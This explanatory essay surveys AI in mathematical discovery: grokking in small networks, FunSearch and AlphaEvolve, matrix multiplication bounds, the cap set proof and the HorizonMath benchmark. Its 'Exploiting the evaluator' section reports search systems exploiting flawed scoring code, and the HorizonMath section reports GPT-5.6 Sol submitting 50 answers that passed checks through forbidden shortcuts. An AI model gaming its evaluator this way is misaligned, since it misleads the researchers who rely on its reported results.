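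Weight decay then removes any frequency that grows more slowly than the decay shrinks it. Wang and colleagues tested this with wrong labels on 10% of the training examples. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training examples, including the wrong labels, and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a moderate amount, it generalised and ignored the wrong labels, and with twice that amount it failed to learn.

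These proofs concern simplified networks, often trained on the complete table, which leaves no unseen examples to generalise to. However, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that researchers have observed similar wave-like features in large language models doing arithmetic. The paper also explains how waves can appear one after another during training.

### Multiplication and permutations

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that multiplication modulo 113 had seemed to need a messier method than addition because earlier researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. With that order, they had found that networks used all the frequencies at once.

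The powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, after which they repeat. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents. For example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so 4 × 3 is 2⁵, which is 2 modulo 5. Nguyen ordered the numbers from 1 to 112 as powers of 3 in the same way, and what had looked disordered showed four clear frequencies. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to one frequency, whereas none did in the usual order.

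Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that, for a network given only arbitrary symbols, multiplication modulo a prime p (excluding zero) is the same task as addition modulo p − 1. The information needed to find the pattern was therefore available four years before anyone used it this way.

Permutations are a harder test, because the order of the two inputs matters and a single angle can't represent a permutation of five objects. Mathematicians describe such systems with representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The smallest building blocks are called irreducible representations, and for modular addition they are the waves.

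*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used these matrices to extend the wave algorithm to permutations. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found a different algorithm in networks trained on the same task, one that sorts permutations into families using smaller groups inside the full group. So researchers can disagree about what a small network has learned even when they can inspect every parameter.

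*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later generalized the theory by proving that, in a simplified network trained on any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where the two differ).

In December 2026, Jeong, Kim and Hwang went further in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* and computed where a network would end up before training it. Their main example was the group of 120 permutations of five objects. Using classical formulas and the group's multiplication table, they found two sets of directions, each spanning 16 of the 120 available dimensions. Either set would be enough to solve the task. Ordinary networks took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise, while a network confined to one of these sets from the start took 150.

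They also predicted the highest accuracy a network could reach if it were kept from using the sets it needed. A network that can represent only whether each permutation is even or odd, for example, can be right on at most one pair in 60, however long it trains. No network exceeded these limits. In networks trained without such restrictions, a median of about 90% of the representation of the inputs, measured by squared size, ended up in one of the predicted sets. This is good evidence that, for tasks of this kind, the long delay is the time a network takes to find the right representation.

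### Is this mathematical discovery?

These experiments are strong evidence that training can produce more than memorised answers. Unlike the short list of rules in Ellenberg's squarefree example, the method researchers found in the network works in every case. The network learned it from 30% of the table, without being given any description of circles, angles or even the order of the numbers.

The result is much weaker evidence of an ability to do mathematical research. Modular addition is trivial for people, who can add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. People chose the problem and supplied the correct answers for training, and gradient descent adjusted the network's parameters to reduce its error on those answers. The trained network handles one finite addition table. It has no input for the number 114 and cannot state, let alone prove, that its method works for other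 values of *p*.

The mathematics was also old. Jeong and colleagues could calculate the network's final solution from textbook formulas, which would have been impossible if the solution had required a new theory. The network wasn't given those formulas, so reaching the same solution is still impressive. But the recent theory explains this by the symmetry of the task and a competition between frequencies, and neither requires anything like a mathematician's reasons for choosing an approach.

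The Pizza algorithm is the best case for saying that a network discovers something when it learns modular addition. Zhong and colleagues learned of the algorithm by studying a network, and said it had not been described before. It was a new way to compute something that everyone could already compute. FunSearch instead found an ordinary program that produced a result new to mathematics, a cap set of 512 vectors.

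Gradient descent also searches differently from FunSearch, which selected among whole programs. It adjusts the parameters of a single network, calculating at each step which small change to each one would reduce the error. It needs no language model or pool of candidates, but its result is a set of numbers that someone must interpret.

Power and colleagues hoped pictures of these networks' internal representations might one day give people intuitions about new mathematical objects. The multiplication result shows why that is difficult, since the pattern was invisible until someone put the numbers in an order number theorists already knew. Researchers might not know which order to try for an object nobody understands yet.

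Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", and AI agents can now do some of this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that proposes competing explanations for features inside a language model and tests them with specially written prompts. Its explanations were better than those from a single attempt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agents that can choose and run some analyses on their own. It also reports that some current tools for examining a network's internals gave these agents no clear advantage.

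## Did later search systems go deeper, or only wider?

Matrix multiplication is a good test of whether later search systems went deeper than FunSearch, because people have worked on it both by looking for small examples and by developing theory. A matrix is a grid of numbers. If one 2×2 matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h), their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). Calculating this directly takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

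- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The entries in the top row of the result are p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅. The entries in the bottom row are p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. For example, the top right entry is p₃ + p₅ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh.

Strassen's method isn't worthwhile for 2 × 2 matrices of single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But its formulas never swap the order of two factors, so the entries can themselves be matrices. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be split into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on ten times, until only single numbers remain. The direct method then needs 8¹⁰ multiplications, about 1.07 billion, and Strassen's needs 7¹⁰, about 282 million. For *n* × *n* matrices, Strassen's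 method reduces the number of multiplications from *n*³ to about *n*^2.807, where the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 7. The extra additions don't change this exponent, because adding two matrices takes only *n*² steps.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because every method must compute the *n*² entries of the result.

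### From 49 products to 48

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 products. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning to play a game in which each move adds one product and the goal is to use as few moves as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it a "specialist". Davis writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because they had been unable to extend it to other problems.

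DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a more general successor to FunSearch. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes as the first improvement on this case in 56 years. If the method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger n×n matrices block by block, the number of multiplications grows as n to the power of about 2.792.

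Davis doubted that this was useful because the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real 4×4 matrices. In the same month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) removed this objection by giving a version that uses only rational numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a more accurate one.

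Davis also objected that theorists already had methods with a power of about 2.37, though completely impractical ones. They come from the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. It starts with an algebraic object that is easy to compute and contains many small matrix multiplications, then discards parts of it until the remaining multiplications no longer overlap.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to this theoretical problem. A refinement of the laser method turns the search for a better bound on the exponent into a large numerical optimisation. The team reformulated this optimisation to adjust about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of this gain came from ordinary gradient descent, before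 they used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimisation program. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound further, to 2.37115924.

By then OpenAI had released AI-generated proofs that lowered the bound to 2.25, a gain about 750 times as large as the one in August. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains the technique behind them. In Strassen's original object, the small multiplications share some variables, and the same index acts as a row number in one and a column number in another. They therefore do not fit together into one large matrix multiplication, and the laser method loses some of what they could contribute. OpenAI's technique makes them fit, with negligible overhead, if one takes enough copies of the object. Applied to Strassen's object, it lowers his bound from 2.479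 to 2.322, which is already lower than four decades of refinements had achieved.

The advance in depth therefore came from a proof. AlphaEvolve had been tuning a method with a known limit. Li notes that researchers had proved in 2015 that a broad version of the laser method could not get below 2.3078 with the object everyone was using. The proof of 2.25 is 13 pages long and, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so there was no small example like the 48 products for an evaluator to score. People have since built on the proof. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends it from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary division, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a constructive and elementary proof.

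### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop of rewriting and scoring programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, list the main differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
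| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, with a benefit |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, detailed context and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

People can also describe the problem to AlphaEvolve's model and give it advice, so the model's mathematical knowledge may now affect the search. This answers part of Davis's criticism of FunSearch.

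Davis called the fall from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected" and wanted to know how DeepMind had achieved it. It is probably partly because one slow call to the model can start a fast search through millions of candidates. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, the model writes a program that looks for a good object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best one found so far, rather than a program that builds an object directly. These programs are often hard to interpret, so people can learn less from them.

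The team also used a generalizer mode, in which a single program has to work for every size of a problem. This is harder, but it can turn a list of examples into a general construction.

Stronger models helped, though not always enough to justify their price. On an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. But on a harder problem about sets of points, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. This is better evidence that mathematical ability mattered than anything in the FunSearch experiments.

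### The 67 problems

The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano worked with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of DeepMind to test AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. For many of the problems, the best known solution was already optimal, so AlphaEvolve could at most match it.

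One success led to a general formula with a proof. It concerned Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a complete line in every direction. Here each point has three coordinates from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime and arithmetic is modulo *p*. Mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. The team asked for one program that would work for many primes, and scored each program on the average size of its sets, adjusted for the size of the prime. AlphaEvolve found a construction for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

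The evaluator had checked only some of those primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, then proved that the set always has *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points, and AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, formalized the proof in Lean. The gain was small because the best earlier construction had the same first two terms and differed only in the remainder. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, a deep subject in number theory. That proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand.

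AlphaEvolve did less well at finding a general rule for the Kakeya needle problem, which is set in the ordinary plane. In one version, *n* thin triangles of height 1 each lean at a different angle, and the task is to slide them sideways so that together they cover as little area as possible. Uri Keich's construction works when *n* is a power of two and uses the binary digits of each triangle's slope. For particular values of *n*, AlphaEvolve took an hour or two to find irregular arrangements that covered less area than Keich's and looked quite unlike his.

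The team then asked for a short, readable program that would work for any *n*. AlphaEvolve had found better examples than Keich, but it did not find a better general rule. The programs it suggested on its own covered more area than Keich's construction when *n* was large. It produced programs of the same kind as Keich's only after the team suggested that construction as a starting point, though these also worked when *n* was not a power of two.

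Advice from people often made this sort of difference. In another problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. AlphaEvolve could not beat the best known bound of 2.6571 until the team showed it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026), which applies evolutionary search to error-correcting codes, similarly lets the generated programs call existing implementations of experts' constructions.

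### Exploiting the evaluator

The team's work on its first problem went wrong because of the evaluator. The goal was to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stayed as large as possible for every shift up to 1. Measuring the overlap requires an integral, which the evaluator only approximated. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it kept producing highly irregular ones that received impossibly high scores because the approximation was badly wrong for them.

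The team would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, which leave much less room for such errors. They had similar trouble on other problems when the evaluator checked only certain points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere. Exact arithmetic closes some of these loopholes but is slower.

Other groups have had the same problem. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) found that programs could exploit several evaluators taken from earlier research. On one signal-processing task, the system scored 0.926 with the original evaluator and 0.795 with the corrected one. A new record is therefore only as reliable as the evaluator that checked it. Evaluator errors are less of a concern for objects such as cap sets, which are easy to check exactly, than for problems about continuous functions.

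### How much do these results matter?

Davis wrote his doubts in June 2025, when DeepMind had published only AlphaEvolve's 13 improved results from more than 50 problems. He concentrated on the result that had attracted the most attention, which concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593. The upper bound was 868, so this closed 0.36% of the gap. Davis thought the two papers that had reached 592 were more interesting. One reached it through a general study of symmetry, with a single paragraph on the 11-dimensional case. The other extended a standard optimisation method and improved the bounds in many dimensions.

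He also objected to a headline in *Nature* that called AlphaEvolve a "general-purpose" science AI, since it can work only on problems whose answers a program can score. But he was impressed by how many different problems it had worked on, because FunSearch had been tried on only four when it was announced. He asked DeepMind to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had not improved the record. The study of 67 problems did this five months later and described AlphaEvolve's failures in detail.

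The best reply to Davis is that breadth and speed are useful in themselves. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but his team got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields they did not know well. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. Tao said that current models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a task people find tedious.

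In this reply, Georgiev and colleagues accept much of what Davis said about depth. They write that AlphaEvolve does best on constructions already within reach that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights".

The smallest hexagon known to hold 11 unit hexagons had sides of 3.9434 until AlphaEvolve found one with sides of 3.9301. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) reports that other researchers then reached 3.9249 with conventional optimisation software, and it reaches 3.9245 with a different evolutionary system. The record before AlphaEvolve had evidently lasted because nobody had tried hard enough to beat it with the available tools.

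The strongest counterexample comes from algebra, where Ellenberg, Williamson and three other mathematicians were studying Bruhat intervals, the sets of permutations between two given ones in a standard ordering. They asked AlphaEvolve for intervals that scored highly on a measure of complexity, and overnight it produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of objects being permuted was a power of two. The group studied those cases and discovered that the intervals formed enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians had overlooked this structure for 50 years.

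Nobody had asked for hypercubes, and the evaluator did not reward them. People recognised the structure, as they had the symmetry in FunSearch's code. A search can therefore lead to a deeper result than its score measures, provided people can read its output and someone knows what to look for.

### Does the evolutionary loop matter?

When the FunSearch team removed evolution from their system, its results were far worse. In later experiments with stronger models, which are told what problem they are working on, evolution made less difference.

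Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem and using models from the same Gemini 2.5 family. AlphaEvolve was not available to them, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. In the simplest alternative, they asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. In another, they showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

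The kissing number was the clearest exception. AlphaEvolve had found 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap doesn't show that the evolutionary loop was responsible. The team could also afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and single runs can mislead. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared evolutionary systems on a problem about placing points so that no three form a small triangle. One system led when each was run once, but a different one led when each was run forty times.

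In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 ways of organising the search on three mathematical problems, using four small and medium-sized models and more than 3.1 million samples. No method was reliably best. Versions of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler methods.

Feedback from the evaluator seems to help, even if a large archive of earlier programs does not. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 40 programming-contest problems, giving each method the same number of tokens. Repeatedly correcting one program using its test results, then starting afresh, scored 1,560 points on average. Writing independent programs and keeping the best scored 1,426, and ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402. Filling the prompt with old programs used so many tokens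 that ShinkaEvolve could test only 27 programs per problem, compared with 54 for the method that corrected one at a time. However, these were not mathematical problems, and the ranking may differ where test results give less information about how to improve a program.

Much of the search in the 121 evolutionary runs studied in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) was repetition or fine-tuning. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run.

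One alternative is to let the model control the search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave a coding agent a database of past attempts and let it choose which to revisit, run its own experiments and change strategy. On eleven mathematical and computing tasks, it matched or beat every fixed evolutionary loop that used the same model. With this design, a stronger model can improve the search as well as the programs.

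The most likely reason for the difference from FunSearch is that newer models can do much more with each sample. Given the problem, one can write a complete optimisation program at the first attempt, so the search depends less on selection over many rounds.

How people state a problem can matter more than the search loop or the number of samples. On an inequality about a function and its Fourier transform, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method Gideoni and colleagues tested also reached 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so the programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

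## Why could this kind of search not prove the upper bound?

Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved the upper bound for cap sets in 2016, seven years before FunSearch raised the lower bound. Their proof is about three pages long and covers every cap set in every dimension. FunSearch could not have found this proof because it could only build cap sets and count their members.

Mathematicians who call the cap set problem solved usually mean the upper bound on the growth factor, which must lie between 2 and 3. In *The card game SET*, Gijswijt states the problem as whether this factor is 3, and the 2016 proof showed that it is less than 2.756. People had therefore answered the main question before FunSearch, although *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits FunSearch with solving the problem.

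### What examples leave open

The largest cap sets in one to six dimensions have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 members. Taking the nth root of the size in n dimensions gives growth factors of 2, 2, 2.08, 2.11, 2.14 and 2.20. From these values alone, the factor could level off near 2.3 or climb to 3 as the dimension increases. Ellenberg and Gijswijt (2017), in *On large subsets of Fnq with no three-term arithmetic progression*, wrote that there had been no consensus on which would happen, even though these exact values were available.

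Failed searches are also weak evidence for an upper bound. Most of FunSearch's runs did not find the 512-vector cap set, so anyone who had seen only those runs might have concluded that no cap set of that size existed.

For three dimensions, Gijswijt gives a short proof that no cap set has ten points, without checking all 8,436,285 ways to choose ten of the 27 points, as a computer could. He splits the space into three parallel planes, each of which can hold at most four points of a cap set. If a cap set had ten points, every plane would hold at least two of them, and some plane would hold only two or three. He then draws the line through two of the points in that plane. Four planes contain this line, and together they cover the whole space. The original plane contains at most one more point of the cap set, and the other three contain at most two more each. That makes at most 2 + 1 + 6 =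 9 points, so ten are impossible.

This settles one dimension, but a bound on the growth factor needs an argument that works in all of them.

### The proof, step by step

Before 2016, the best upper bounds came from Fourier analysis, which describes a set as a combination of waves. A large set without lines must be unevenly spread, so some section of the space with one dimension fewer contains more than its share of the set. Repeating the argument inside that section raises the density again, and the density cannot pass 100%. In 1995, Roy Meshulam used this to show that a cap set in *n* dimensions fills at most a constant times 1/*n* of the space. Michael Bateman and Nets Katz improved this bound slightly in 2012. According to Quanta Magazine's *Simple Set Game Proof Stuns Mathematicians* (2016), the best earlier result allowed a cap set in 200 dimensions to fill about 0.5% of the space,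 and the 2016 proof cut this to 0.0000043%.

*Recent progress on bounds for sets with no three terms in arithmetic* (Peluse, 2022) presents the proof in a symmetric form that Terence Tao devised soon afterwards. It begins with a formula that tests whether three vectors *x*, *y* and *z* add to zero. Modulo 3, 1 − *w*² equals 1 when *w* is 0, and 0 when *w* is 1 or 2. The formula *F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) is the product of *n* factors of this form, one for each coordinate, where *w* is the sum of the three vectors' entries in that coordinate. The product is 1 if the vectors add to zero and 0 if they don't. Each factor has degree 2, so *F* is a polynomial of degree 2*n*.

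In a cap set *A*, no three distinct vectors add to zero, and two equal vectors and a different one never do. So when *x*, *y* and *z* all come from *A*, *F* is 1 exactly when they are the same vector. The values of *F* then form a cube of numbers, with one position along each edge for every member of *A*, and the only nonzero entries lie on the diagonal. This is the only step in the proof that uses the fact that *A* is a cap set.

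The next step is to measure how complicated this cube is. For an ordinary table of numbers, the simplest pieces are tables where each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. The rank of a table is the smallest number of these pieces that add up to it. A table with *m* nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank *m*. Tao extended rank to cubes, using pieces that are a function of one vector times any function of the other two. The slice rank of a cube is the smallest number of these pieces that add up to it.

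The slice rank of the diagonal cube is |*A*|, the number of vectors in *A*. One piece for each diagonal entry is enough. To see that fewer are not enough, suppose that fewer than |*A*| pieces add up to the cube, and that *k* of them consist of a function of *z* times a function of *x* and *y*. By linear algebra, we can choose a weight for each *z*, with at least |*A*| − *k* of the weights nonzero, so that the weighted sum over *z* makes all *k* of those pieces zero. The same sum turns the cube into a table with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank at least |*A*| − *k*. But fewer than |*A*| − *k* pieces are left, and each becomes a table of rank at most 1, so they cannot add up to this table.

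The decisive step is to multiply out *F* into a sum of monomials, which are products of entries. In three dimensions, one of them is *x*₁*x*₂ · *y*₁*y*₃² · *z*₂. Each monomial's degree, the sum of its exponents, is at most 2*n*, so at least one of its *x*, *y* and *z* parts has degree at most 2*n*/3. In the example that limit is 2, and the *z* part has degree 1. We can then group the monomials by a low-degree part. The monomials grouped under *z*₂ add up to *z*₂ times some function of *x* and *y*, which is a single piece. The slice rank is therefore at most 3*N*, where *N* is the number of monomials in *n* variables with exponents 0, 1 or 2 and degree at most 2*n*/3. Since the slice rank is also |*A*|, the cap set has at most 3*N* members.

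The remaining step is to count *N*. There are 3ⁿ monomials, and their average degree is *n*, so those of degree 2*n*/3 or less become rarer as *n* grows. We can bound *N* by giving each monomial a weight of 0.6 raised to the power of its degree. The weights add up to (1 + 0.6 + 0.36)ⁿ, or 1.96ⁿ. Each of the *N* low-degree monomials has a weight of at least 0.6^(2*n*/3), which is about 0.7114ⁿ. So *N* is at most about (1.96/0.7114)ⁿ, which is less than 2.756ⁿ. Any number between 0 and 1 could replace 0.6, and the best choice, about 0.593, gives the growth factor of 2.75511 that Gijswijt quotes.

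The bound is weak in low dimensions. In four dimensions *N* is 15, so the bound is 45, but the true maximum is 20. In eight dimensions the bound is 2,781, which doesn't help decide whether 513 is possible. The proof is valuable because it limits the growth in all dimensions.

### Why it surprised people

Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach came up with the idea of grouping monomials by a low-degree part. On 5 May 2016 they posted a proof for a related problem, where entries take four values instead of three, that lowered the upper bound from nearly 4ⁿ to 3.61ⁿ. They applied a polynomial to combinations of two vectors, so that one part of every monomial had at most half the degree and the resulting table had low rank. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that this was a "very inventive move".

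Within ten days, he and Gijswijt had independently adapted it to cap sets. They needed a polynomial that was zero at more points than the original argument required but nonzero at many others. They showed by counting dimensions that such a polynomial exists if the cap set is too large. Tao's version uses the explicit polynomial *F* instead.

The proof is short because it needs little information about cap sets. Once *F* is diagonal, the rest is general algebra and counting, with no division into cases. Timothy Gowers said that he understood it in half an hour. But for decades experts had been refining Fourier arguments, which Tao called the "conventional wisdom". Ellenberg had thought that polynomials had "no purchase" on the cap set problem. Other mathematicians soon used the method to prove a conjecture about overlapping sets and to rule out one approach to faster matrix multiplication.

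The bound has improved little since. Jiang (2021), in *Improved explicit upper bounds for the Cap Set Problem*, improved it by a factor of √*n*, which leaves the growth factor unchanged. *A superlinear improvement on line-free sets* still listed this as the best improvement in May 2026. Further progress is difficult because the same argument also works for a looser problem, with three separate lists of vectors in place of one set, and that problem has examples that grow as fast as the bound allows. Examples cannot prove the upper bound, but these show that the argument cannot lower the growth factor. As *On the Erdős–Ginzburg–Ziv Problem in large dimension* (2023) explains, a better bound for cap sets has to make essential use of the fact that all three vectors come from the same set.

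### Why an unfinished proof earns no score

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* lists three conditions under which FunSearch works best: a fast evaluator, a graded score that registers small improvements, and a skeleton with one part that the search can change separately. Davis suspected that FunSearch works only under these conditions. He added that the problem must have a rich range of better and worse solutions, and that the search must be able to reach a function that produces a good solution when put into the skeleton.

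Cap sets meet these conditions, because a set of 480 vectors is better than one of 470, and a small change to the priority function may turn one into the other. The FunSearch team contrasted theorem proving, which they placed outside the system's scope, with MAX-SAT, a problem in which the aim is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of logical conditions. A candidate that satisfies 90 out of 100 conditions is a useful step towards one that satisfies 91.

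The upper bound does not meet the condition about the score. Without the grouping by low-degree parts, the proof would still contain the polynomial, the diagonal cube and its exact slice rank, and every statement would be correct. But it would give only the bound 3ⁿ, the total number of vectors, which was obvious from the start. The upper bound does not meet the third condition either, because the polynomial, the definition of rank and the grouping are not useful separately.

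A proof can meet only one of this search's conditions, a fast evaluator. *Formalizing the Solution to the Cap Set Problem* describes a version of the Ellenberg–Gijswijt argument written in Lean, so by 2019 a computer could check this upper bound. But Lean either accepts or rejects a complete proof. A program could score partial proofs by counting the unproved steps, but the last remaining step may be as hard as the whole theorem, or false.

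Proofs of upper bounds do have one natural graded score, the bound itself. The best bound improved between 1995 and 2012. But in April 2016 this score would have guided a search badly, because all the best-scoring proofs used Fourier analysis. A search that built new proofs from the best old ones would have kept refining the Fourier proofs and ranked a half-finished polynomial argument below them.

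### HorizonMath, a benchmark of checkable answers

Being easy to check is also a convenient property for a benchmark. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 problems, ten with known solutions and the rest unsolved, into a test called HorizonMath. Every answer must be an explicit object or formula that a program can check, and none of the problems asks for a proof. There are three kinds:

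| Kind of problem | Example | What the program checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact formula | A formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425 | Agreement with the known value, normally to 20 digits |
| Better example | Seven rows of six whole numbers, each starting at 0, in which all differences within rows are distinct and no number exceeds 111 | The rules, and whether the largest number beats the published 112 |
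| First example | Three 10 × 10 Latin squares, every two of which are orthogonal | Every required property, pass or fail |

In a Latin square, each symbol appears once in every row and column. Two are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible pair of symbols exactly once.

Only problems of the second kind come with the graded score that FunSearch needs. A formula that agrees with an integral to five digits may have nothing to do with the right one, and a nearly orthogonal set of squares may not lead to an orthogonal set. Some problems with easily checked answers are therefore unsuited to score-guided search. The check also gives no credit for proving that a solution doesn't exist, so if no three such Latin squares exist, every model will fail that problem, even one that proves they don't exist.

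GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 13 problems, or 11.5%, at its highest reasoning setting. Seven were among the ten that people had already solved and six were new, including three that GPT-5.4 Pro had also solved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models solved none of the unsolved problems. The figures exclude OpenAI's Astra, which had already settled several longstanding questions, so they understate what AI could do by the time of the test.

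GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced 50 answers that passed the numerical check but used forbidden shortcuts. A second language model screened these out. Even an allowed formula that matches 20 digits is still only a very good conjecture. Experts checked all six new answers, and Wang and colleagues propose adding problems that require a proof, which Lean would check.

### What search can do for a universal claim

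Candidate counterexamples to a universal claim can often be given a graded score. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes reinforcement learning systems that build graphs (networks of points joined by edges) one edge at a time. If the conjecture is that some quantity never exceeds a limit, the system scores each graph by how close it comes to exceeding that limit, and any graph that exceeds it disproves the conjecture.

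Not every counterexample is easy to check. Borsuk's conjecture was that any bounded shape in *d* dimensions can be cut into *d* + 1 parts that are all smaller across than the original. Confirming that a shape is a counterexample requires a proof that *no* way of cutting it works, which is another universal claim. The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 include a disproof of this conjecture in nine dimensions (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in that release, or 21%. Most of the others were general proofs, which a search for examples could not have produced even with a perfect evaluator.

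Search can also improve an upper bound after people have proved a theorem that turns the bound into an optimisation problem. A small example is the choice of 0.6 in the cap set proof. Every choice gives a valid bound, so a program could try thousands of values and settle on one near 0.593, but it could not discover why the choice matters. In a larger example, one of the new HorizonMath answers improves an upper bound for Ramsey numbers, which measure how big a network must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. The adjustments to the laser method for matrix multiplication were also optimisations of this kind.

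Finally, a search could in principle run over proofs, with Lean as the evaluator. In May 2016, within ten days of Croot, Lev and Pach posting their argument, two people had separately used it to prove the cap set bound. A search that started from the same argument might have proved the bound too, but before that argument was posted, there was no similar proof to start from.

AI can still prove upper bounds in other ways. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included new upper bounds on the size of binary codes, which are sets of strings of 0s and 1s in which any two strings differ in at least a given number of places. As with cap sets, these bounds rule out any set above a certain size, and the improvement is exponential. A model found the argument and then wrote it in Lean. In November, *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds* (2026)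 credited Claude with contributing to both the search for constructions and the proofs for a close relative of the cap set problem.

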